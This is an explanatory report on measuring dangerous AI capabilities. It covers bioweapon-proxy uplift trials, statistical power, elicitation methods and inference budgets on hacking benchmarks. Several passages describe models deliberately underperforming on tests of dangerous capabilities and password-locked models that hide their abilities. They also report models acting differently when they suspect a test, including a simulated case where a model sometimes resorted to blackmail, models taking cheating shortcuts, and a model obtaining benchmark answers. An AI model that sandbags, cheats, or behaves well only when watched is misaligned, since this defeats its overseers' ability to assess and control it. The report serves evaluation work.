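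The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

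Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other measures looked better for AI:

- 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This just missed significance (*p* = 0.059).
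- Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025).
- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. This analysis deserves less trust than the planned one because they chose it after seeing the data, and a few favourable results are likely by chance among so many comparisons. Still, an advantage on nearly every step fits a modest benefit better than none.

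The trial was a proxy for making a weapon, and it was easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the work. But the participants could work only four hours a day and could not study the subject at home. Many also got less out of the models than a practised user might have. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't set an upper bound on how much later models would help.

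### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A significance test of this kind assumes that AI makes no difference, and rejects that assumption only if the data are surprising enough. If the trial is too small, the test may fail to reject the assumption even when AI does make a difference. In this trial, the confidence interval includes both a fall of about three quarters in the completion rate and a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%, more than two and a half times as high.

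The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central sequence. Outside experts and skilled forecasters guessed 12% and 27% for the same groups. So few people in either group completed it that most participants provided no information about whether AI helped. Growing cells, however, was easier than the researchers had expected. As with Zero Energy, experts had misjudged how difficult their tests would be. The 22 smaller steps still provided some information because they covered a wider range of difficulty.

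Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. In Mayo's terms, the claim that AI doesn't double the odds has not passed a severe test, because the trial would probably have found no significant difference even if AI did double them. If AI had no effect, a trial like this would find no significant difference at least 95% of the time. That result is therefore about two-thirds as likely if AI doubles the odds as it is if AI has no effect (0.64/0.95). Someone who thought doubling and no effect equally likely beforehand should now give doubling about a 40% chance. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives about 22%.

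An *equivalence test* asks the question the other way round. It starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter and requires the data to disprove it. The researcher first chooses a margin, *M*, the smallest increase that would be worrying. The hypotheses are then

$$H_0: \text{risk ratio} \ge M \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \text{risk ratio} < M.$$

A full equivalence test also sets a lower margin, to rule out a large decrease. A safety claim needs only the upper margin, because a decrease would mean that the AI makes weapons harder to build, which is not a safety concern. The researcher can conclude that any increase is smaller than *M* only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below *M*. A small trial produces a wide interval and usually fails this test, so anyone who wants to claim that the model is safe has to collect enough data.

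At the usual 5% error rate for a one-sided test, the upper end of the interval in this trial is roughly 2.2. The published figure of 2.62 is higher because that interval is two-sided. The table applies three possible margins and gives the estimated number of people each group would need for an 80% chance of passing if AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded without it. All these figures are approximate because there were so few completions.

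| Margin *M* | Does this trial rule out an increase that large? | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | No | about 1,070 |
| 2 times | No | about 365 |
| 3 times | Yes | about 145 |

The trial had only about half the recommended number of people, so it was partly luck that it passed at a margin of three. Even if AI made no difference, a trial of this size could easily have had seven completions in the AI group instead of four, and it would then have failed at that margin too.

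A researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since afterwards it is easy to find one that the data satisfy. The margin should depend on the threat the developer is worried about. CB-1, for example, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training, and somebody has to decide whether doubling a small chance of success counts. Making the tasks easier would reduce the number of participants needed, because more people would complete them. If 30% of the internet group succeeded, ruling out a doubling would take only about 60 people in each group. But the easier tasks would be less like making a weapon, and the developer would have to argue that a model that doesn't help with them wouldn't help with the harder work either.

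## Getting the model's best performance

Even well-chosen tasks show only what the model did for the people who ran the test. In 2024, for example, two researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, reran part of Meta's CyberSecEval 2. Most models had scored badly on it, and Meta had concluded that language models were unlikely, for the time being, to change how people exploit software flaws. When the researchers used Naptime, which they had developed, GPT-4 Turbo's score jumped.

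Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the tests made the work unrealistically hard. In each one, the model was given a program's source code and had to produce an input that would break the program. It had to answer at once, in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. Naptime instead let the model reason at length, browse the code, run small programs, watch the target in a debugger and try again after a near miss.

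The 5%, 71% and 100% that Barnett and Thiergart report as the share of flaws exploited are average scores, in which a partly successful answer earns partial credit. The scores were 0.05 in Meta's paper, 0.71 for one attempt with Naptime, and 1.00 for the best of ten attempts. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's procedure on the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.02.

An input whose length fell within a certain four-byte range earned half a point, and every success under the repeated original procedure was one of these half-point results. If Glazunov and Brand had counted only full solutions, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored zero, even with twenty attempts per task, on tests it could solve completely with better software.

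The gap was much smaller on a second class of flaw, advanced memory corruption. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand added just a tool that makes a program crash visibly whenever it misuses memory. Naptime raised the score only to 0.36 on a single attempt, but to 0.76 when they counted the best of twenty attempts. So the elicitation gap on one kind of task is a poor guide to the gap on another, even for the same model and software.

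A 2026 comparison shows a smaller difference. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. The model scored 84.3% with one copy working alone and 88.5% with several working together, which removed about a quarter of the failures. This is only weak evidence that elicitation matters less than it used to, because the score could have risen by at most 15.7 points and the single copy could already search the web, whereas GPT-4 Turbo started without any tools.

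### From prompts to fine-tuning

Rewording a prompt takes little effort, and it can show that a model failed because it misunderstood the task. Glazunov and Brand noticed in the records of their runs that the smaller models seemed held back because the prompt never mentioned a vulnerability. They added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability. The score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with the best of twenty attempts.

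Tools take more work to set up, but they can reveal a skill that an unrelated weakness was hiding. To exploit a buffer overflow, for example, a model may have to convert whole numbers into their 32-bit form, and a single mistake makes the attack fail. A model that understands the flaw but is unreliable at arithmetic will fail if it has to do the conversion itself, but succeed if it can run a short program to do it.

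But a model also has to be able to use the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow tests with Naptime and 0.19 without it, counting the best of twenty attempts in both cases. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to chain so many tool calls together and would probably do better with a simpler set-up. An evaluator who gives every model the same elaborate tools may underestimate the weaker ones.

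The next step up is a *scaffold*, software that organises the model's work. It typically runs the model in a loop, returning the result of each action and letting the model choose the next one. Naptime allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. The loop matters most on tasks that human experts also solve by trial and error. A good scaffold can take skilled programmers a long time to write, and it may not suit another model or task.

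An evaluator can also run the model several times and choose the best answer. Glazunov and Brand hoped a model would consider several theories about a flaw within one attempt, but found this very inefficient and made separate attempts instead. Choosing the best answer works well when a computer can check each one, such as when the aim is to crash a program. Extra attempts use more computing, which is part of the inference budget.

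Fine-tuning is usually the method that takes the most resources. The evaluator needs the developer's permission to train the model, and either examples of good work or a way to grade the model's own attempts. But fine-tuning can reveal abilities that no prompt known to the evaluator would.

### Experiments on models with a known ability

Evaluators can't normally tell how much of a model's ability a method has brought out, because they don't know its full ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) solved this by using models whose full ability the researchers knew. Each model did well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise performed like a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

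Fine-tuning on good examples worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as programs or mathematical solutions, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer contains much less information than a program. When the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training also helped quickly, but performance stayed well below the known maximum.

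Training on one kind of problem usually recovered performance on other kinds locked with the same password, and sometimes even on kinds locked with a different one. Training on problems from an area that the researchers hadn't locked worked less well. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model only on harmless tasks might therefore miss an ability that the model hides only on dangerous ones.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning*, which needs no examples. The model attempts each problem, a grader marks the answers right or wrong, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was so weak at the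 start that it rarely found a correct solution to learn from.

In 2025, other researchers tested more methods on models whose abilities were harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting still worked fairly well, especially when combined with other techniques. *Activation steering*, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse recovered the most resistant models' abilities. The success of training against refusal is mildly encouraging for evaluators who rely on a helpful-only model, though people had hidden these abilities on purpose.

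Fine-tuning probably works better than prompting because it changes the model's weights. A prompt leaves them unchanged, so it works only if it happens to trigger the hidden behaviour. A locked model already has the ability to answer well, and training only has to make it use that ability more often. This takes little information, and Donoway and colleagues use the amount of information needed to distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching a new one.

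These experiments probably overstate how well fine-tuning works. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to perform well on the tasks, either before or while training them to hide the ability, so good performance may have been unusually easy to recover. Small models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many fine-tuning examples as models that learned to hide it later. The researchers also did not test the case where a developer deliberately tries to defeat fine-tuning. Testing a method on locked models can expose a weakness, but a method that passes may still fail on a real model.

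### Skills that no human has

Fine-tuning on examples also helps little with skills that no human has, because nobody can write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a similar case by training their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own maximum, and more examples didn't close the gap. The researchers point out that this weakens one of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations, which tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

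Reinforcement learning can partly overcome this limit because it requires a reliable grader instead of an expert demonstrator. A computer can confirm that a cyberattack has worked even if no human could have carried it out. Grading is much harder in biology, where it may require a laboratory experiment.

Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the invented example, the evaluator's 300 runs include no successes, so there is nothing to reward. The evaluator could start with easier versions of the tasks or with examples of middling quality. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, starting with such examples often brought models to a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. If the model still never succeeds, the evaluator can't tell from the training whether the model lacks the ability or never happened to use it.

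### Finding out why a model failed

Before trying any of this, an evaluator should read the *transcripts*, the full records of what the model wrote and did in each run. The summary score is zero whether the model made a full attempt and failed or spent the whole run waiting for a broken program.

| Cause of a low score | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or answers vaguely and leaves out the important part | Use a helpful-only model, or reword the request |
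| Broken tools | Error messages, or commands that stop before they finish | Repair the set-up, check it on an easy task and run the test again |
| Poor instructions | The model solves a different problem or uses the wrong format | State the goal and the format plainly |
| A faulty copy of the model | Scores well below the developer's own on a standard test | Check the settings, or use another provider |
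| Recognising a test | The model mentions a test, or its internal activity suggests that it suspects one | Make the task more realistic, and compare scores with and without the clues |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model fails easy items but solves harder ones, or improves sharply after very little training | Fine-tune the model on the task |

The fourth cause is easy to overlook because the transcripts may look normal. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the British and American ones. It warns that a provider may run a model with less precise numbers, a lower limit on how much text it can process at once, or a software fault. It recommends comparing a few results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

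Tool problems still affect evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached CB-2. Low scores from a repeat of the exercise, with these problems fixed, would support that conclusion better.

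The number of transcripts an evaluator should read depends on how common a fault must be to matter. If a tenth of the failures came from a broken tool, an evaluator who read 29 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample should include every task, since a fault may affect only some of them. The ten-minute limit in the invented example applied to every run, so a single transcript with a cut-off command could have revealed it. After removing the limit, the evaluator would have to restart the count, because the first 300 failures provide almost no evidence about the repaired set-up.

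When there are thousands of runs to review, evaluators can use another model to scan them for refusals, errors and mentions of testing. The International Network advises checking the scanner against human judgments on a sample. It also advises checking whether the tested model inflated its score by finding the answers online or exploiting a fault in the grading.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to detect, because if a model does it well, the transcript looks like an honest failure. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari summarises a 2026 report in which Anthropic accepts that a model could temporarily do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people told it to or by its own choice. Such a model might be trying to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic does not say that any of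 its models has passed a capability assessment this way.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Evaluators therefore try to measure how often a model can tell the difference. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model may also suspect one without writing it down.

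Anthropic therefore looks inside the model as well. In its automated behavioural audit, it puts a model through many simulated situations to see how it behaves. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signals connect the suspicion of a test to a concrete choice the model made. A post by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored at least 6:

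| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The audit measures conduct, such as whether a model deceives people, rather than skill, so the first row doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 held back on 43% of its capability tests. A score of 6 also doesn't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

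The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect, so readers don't know how far to adjust their confidence in its results. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic does acknowledge in general terms that the new models' frequent suspicion makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

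The complaint is fair, because Anthropic has measured such an effect before. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to fake or suspicious situations in that model. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports a later experiment in a simulated office, where Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail until the researchers switched off similar signals, after which it sometimes did.

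An easier way to measure the effect is to change what the model reads. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one obvious clue in one artificial task. It also measures the models' propensity to cheat rather than their capability.

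Evaluators could use the same design to study capability. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks when they look like ordinary work, but only 20 of 100 similar tasks when the prompt mentions a safety test. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the evaluator should distrust low scores on any tests the model can recognise. The model has to solve some of the tasks, because if it failed all of them in both conditions, the evaluator couldn't tell whether mentioning a test made a difference.

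The results of suppressing internal signals are harder to interpret, since doing so may damage the model's other abilities. If the score rises, the model was able to do more than it had shown, but if the score falls or stays the same, the damage may have hidden a real improvement.

Recognising a test can raise a model's score as well as lower it. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. This makes the score too high as a measure of web research, but it also demonstrates a skill the test wasn't meant to measure.

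### Tuning on some tasks and measuring on others

When an evaluator tries many prompts and tools, the best score may be partly due to luck. In another invented case, an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 10%. If the results vary independently, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 18.5%, but the prompt that earned it would average 10% on new tasks.

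The AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, partly to prevent such mistakes. Its researchers begin by choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a small pilot study. As they work, they look for and fix gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They record every attempt, including those that made no difference, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

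The protocol also requires researchers to keep the tasks they use for tuning apart from those they use for the final measurement. The International Network, which refers evaluators to the institute's protocol for details, describes three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, on which researchers experiment by hand and watch how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts, settings and tools.
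- An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which they don't look at until the tuning is complete.

The International Network calls failing to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its percentages for dividing the tasks are only a starting point, since the number of tasks in a set matters more than the share. It wrote the guidance mainly for tests simpler than long hacking runs, but notes that many of the practices also apply to such runs.

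With only ten tasks, the evaluator in the main invented example would have two or three left for the final measurement after tuning. If each task counts as one trial, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The best solution would be to add more tasks. But if the evaluator also runs its final set-up on the tuning tasks and the model fails them all, the evaluator can reasonably count those failures too. Tuning on a task tends to make success on that task more likely, so a failure there is, if anything, stronger evidence. Keeping the two sets of tasks separate matters much more when the model has some successes, because tuning might explain them.

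Researchers also have to keep the scoring fixed while they change everything else. The International Network distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator judges them. The way answers are produced can differ between models if the aim is to get the best from each, but the judging should stay the same. Otherwise a higher score may come from more lenient grading.

### Deciding when to stop

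An evaluator could go on improving prompts and software indefinitely. The AI Security Institute's instruction to exhaust the useful prompting techniques sets a demanding standard, but its description of the protocol gives no formal stopping rule. Evaluators can still fix some conditions before they begin, and stop when they have met all of them:

- A sample of transcripts from every task shows the model making a real attempt with working tools.
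- The same set-up succeeds on easier tasks, or with a stronger model.
- Several different kinds of improvement in a row have failed to raise the score on the tuning tasks.
- The evaluator has put in at least as much skilled effort as the reference actor could.
- If the model might be sandbagging, the evaluator has also fine-tuned it on the dangerous task or has other evidence that it is trying.

The third condition can mislead on its own, so the improvements have to be of different kinds. On a corrected version of the memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 under a simple prompt, whether the best result was taken from ten attempts or twenty. An evaluator who tried only more attempts would have concluded that the score had reached its limit, but Naptime raised it to 0.55.

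A score that stays at zero is even less informative, because the model may be making progress that isn't scored. If only the tenth step of an attack counts, a change that takes the model from the first step to the ninth leaves the score at zero. The evaluator should therefore record how far each run gets or tune on easier tasks of the same type, where an improvement would be visible.

Ten failed improvements still leave considerable doubt. If the ten are a fair sample of the ideas people might try, the zero-success bound is compatible with up to 26% of such ideas being helpful. The sample is rarely fair, because evaluators usually try their most promising ideas first, which makes the rest less likely to work, but a team can also share a blind spot that an outsider would not have.

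The reference actor gives evaluators a firmer basis for deciding when to stop elicitation. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation to represent attackers with different technical skill, subject knowledge and computing they can afford. An evaluator concerned about novices can stop much earlier than one concerned about a state. The invented group consists of three people with ordinary training in network security who each have three months, or about nine months of work in total. An evaluator who spent two weeks on the prompts and software has probably not matched them, unless its staff are much more skilled or have better tools.

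The same group has no access to the weights. If it also can't fine-tune the model through the developer's service, the evaluator doesn't need fine-tuning to match what the group could do, but may still need it to check that the model wasn't holding back.

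## How the computing budget changes the result

Suppose the small group in the invented example pays $10 per million tokens. Its $10,000 buys 500 runs of 2 million tokens, 10 runs of 100 million, or a single run of a billion. The evaluator's 300 failed runs are evidence only about the first option. If an attack takes 40 million tokens, those runs all ended long before the model could have finished.

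AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### Reading a capability curve

A *capability curve* shows how a model's score changes as its inference budget grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, draw it from the logs of long runs. If run $i$ reaches its best score, $s_i$, after $\kappa_i$ tokens, it counts as zero up to that point and as $s_i$ from then on. For $N$ runs, the curve at a budget of $t$ tokens is the average:

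$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. On pass-or-fail tasks, this is just the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used $t$ tokens.

If the score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, it is a lower bound, because a larger budget would probably have raised it. If the score has levelled off, extra tokens have stopped helping with the tools, prompts and stopping rules used in that test. With different ones, the score might start rising again.

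McFadyen and colleagues judge whether scores have levelled off by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit. They call the remaining growth weak if, at that rate, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. A model that never succeeds meets this criterion because it scores zero at both points. A null result can therefore look like a plateau even if the model would start succeeding at a slightly larger budget. Here too, the evaluator needs a measure that varies even when the model never succeeds, such as the number of steps completed.

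In a review of ways to measure the ability of AI agents, METR (2026) considers a single score good enough if the computing budget is reasonable to start with and increasing it hardly changes the score. Logs from a long run may not show accurately how the model would score on a smaller budget. METR notes that the first 2 million tokens of a long run may differ from a run in which the model is told it has only 2 million, just as someone who expects to work for a week may approach a task differently from someone who expects to work for a day. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

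### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They tested six of the models on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also added existing AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a separate model judged that the tested model was repeating itself. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved.

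| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in this study | Average gain from the larger limit | Curve at the larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Rising for most newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Flat for most models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Rising for all six |
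| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Flat for all six |
| 71 short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | Rising for all ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | Rising for three of five |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because it comes from using only about 37% more tokens. At the same rate, a tenfold increase in tokens would add about nine points.

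On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the answers may depend on what a model already knows, that the automated grader may miss further improvement, or that the software may not suit the task. AISI finds that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A plateau on medical questions is therefore weak evidence that hacking scores would also level off.

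Newer models gained more from large budgets. They solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks that the researchers could compare, and solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly reports that the largest useful budget grows over time, although performance eventually levels off in every period of model releases. A limit that was generous for last year's models may therefore be too low for newer ones.

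Readers often can't tell whether this has happened, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks gave no token limit.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A larger computing budget allows longer runs or more runs. A longer run gives the model time to explore, notice a mistake and recover from it. In a new run, the model starts over without any wrong idea it was following in the last one, but it also loses its progress.

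McFadyen and colleagues compared spending the same total number of tokens on one run or on ten, and counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |

The flat curve on HealthBench therefore reflected a limit on single runs. Starting again raised the score by 28 points without using more tokens. To count successes, the researchers treated any score above the median as a pass. The gain is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is best. The grader could do this, but a person without an answer key might not be able to.

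On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs sharing a token budget began to outperform a single run with the same budget at about 219,000 tokens. The mathematics and software benchmarks required much larger budgets: roughly 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, 5 to 10 million on Terminal-Bench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With less, each of the ten runs was too short to make enough progress. Newer models gained less from multiple runs, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did slightly worse with ten runs than with one.

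Letting a model submit several answers within one run also raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points if the model learned which answers were wrong and 9 if it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16 and 13 points, and on the other three benchmarks feedback made no significant difference. A test of hacking should normally provide this feedback, because real attackers can usually see whether they got in.

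*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examined open-ended tasks, where a solution can always be improved. Long runs gained a lot early on, but eventually did worse than independent fresh attempts with the same number of tokens. Human contestants in past programming competitions, by contrast, kept improving at an increasing rate. Neither long runs nor fresh attempts are always better, so an evaluator who has tried only one has not tested some plans that an attacker might use.

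### Why a fixed limit fails the longest tasks first

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have suggested that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

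The Last Ones is a more extreme case. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports six of ten for a later version. With a limit of 2 million tokens, the simulation would have given no evidence about whether these models could carry out the whole attack, however many times AISI ran it.

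The number of steps completed would still have been informative at a smaller budget. It also helps explain why a model's progress levels off. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

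AISI summarises a model's performance on its shorter hacking tasks with a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. To find the horizon, it fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and takes the length at which the curve falls to 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed about 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

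Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is much less certain, because in May 2026 the longest task in the suite was 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Progress also appears faster at the higher limit, where the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper than at the lower one.

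AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit for tracking progress, even though it understates what models can do, because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. That is a good reason to use a low limit when comparing models, but the resulting horizon isn't an upper bound on what any of them can do.

Longer tasks suffer most from a fixed limit because they take more tokens. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens that any model needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The relationship was roughly

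$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human hours})^{b}, \qquad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that this part of the effect isn't really a matter of buying better performance with extra computing. Bigger jobs take more work, for people as well as for models. On that view, an evaluator who gives a model 2 million tokens for a 20-hour attack is like an employer who gives someone an hour for a week's work and concludes that they lack the skill.

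Individual tasks follow this trend only loosely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' ratings of difficulty only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used on coding tasks. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. It also found that using more tokens did not always go with better results. This conflicts with AISI's findings less than it seems to, because AISI studied a much wider range of task lengths and counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, which leaves out tokens that a model wasted. Still, the variation between tasks means that an evaluator should allow a task several times the tokens the trend predicts.

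### Finding the group's best plan

To see how much the choice of plan can matter, suppose every run uses its whole limit, runs succeed independently, and the invented model's success rate depends on run length as follows.

| Invented case: tokens per run | Cost per run | Success rate per run | Runs for $10,000 | Chance of at least one success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $20 | 0.01% | 500 | 5% | $200,000 |
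| 20 million | $200 | 1% | 50 | 39% | $20,000 |
| 100 million | $1,000 | 4% | 10 | 34% | $25,000 |

The evaluator would have about a 97% chance of seeing all 300 short runs fail, but the group would have a 39% chance of breaking in if it chose runs of 20 million tokens.

The last column shows a measure that Irregular proposes, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, this cost per success first falls as the budget per run grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. It then rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. When each run has a small chance of success, the run length with the lowest cost per success also gives an attacker the best chance of succeeding at least once, so evaluators should test that length most thoroughly. If no run succeeds, the evaluator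 can't calculate the cost per success and has to look for the low point on easier tasks, though harder tasks probably need longer runs.

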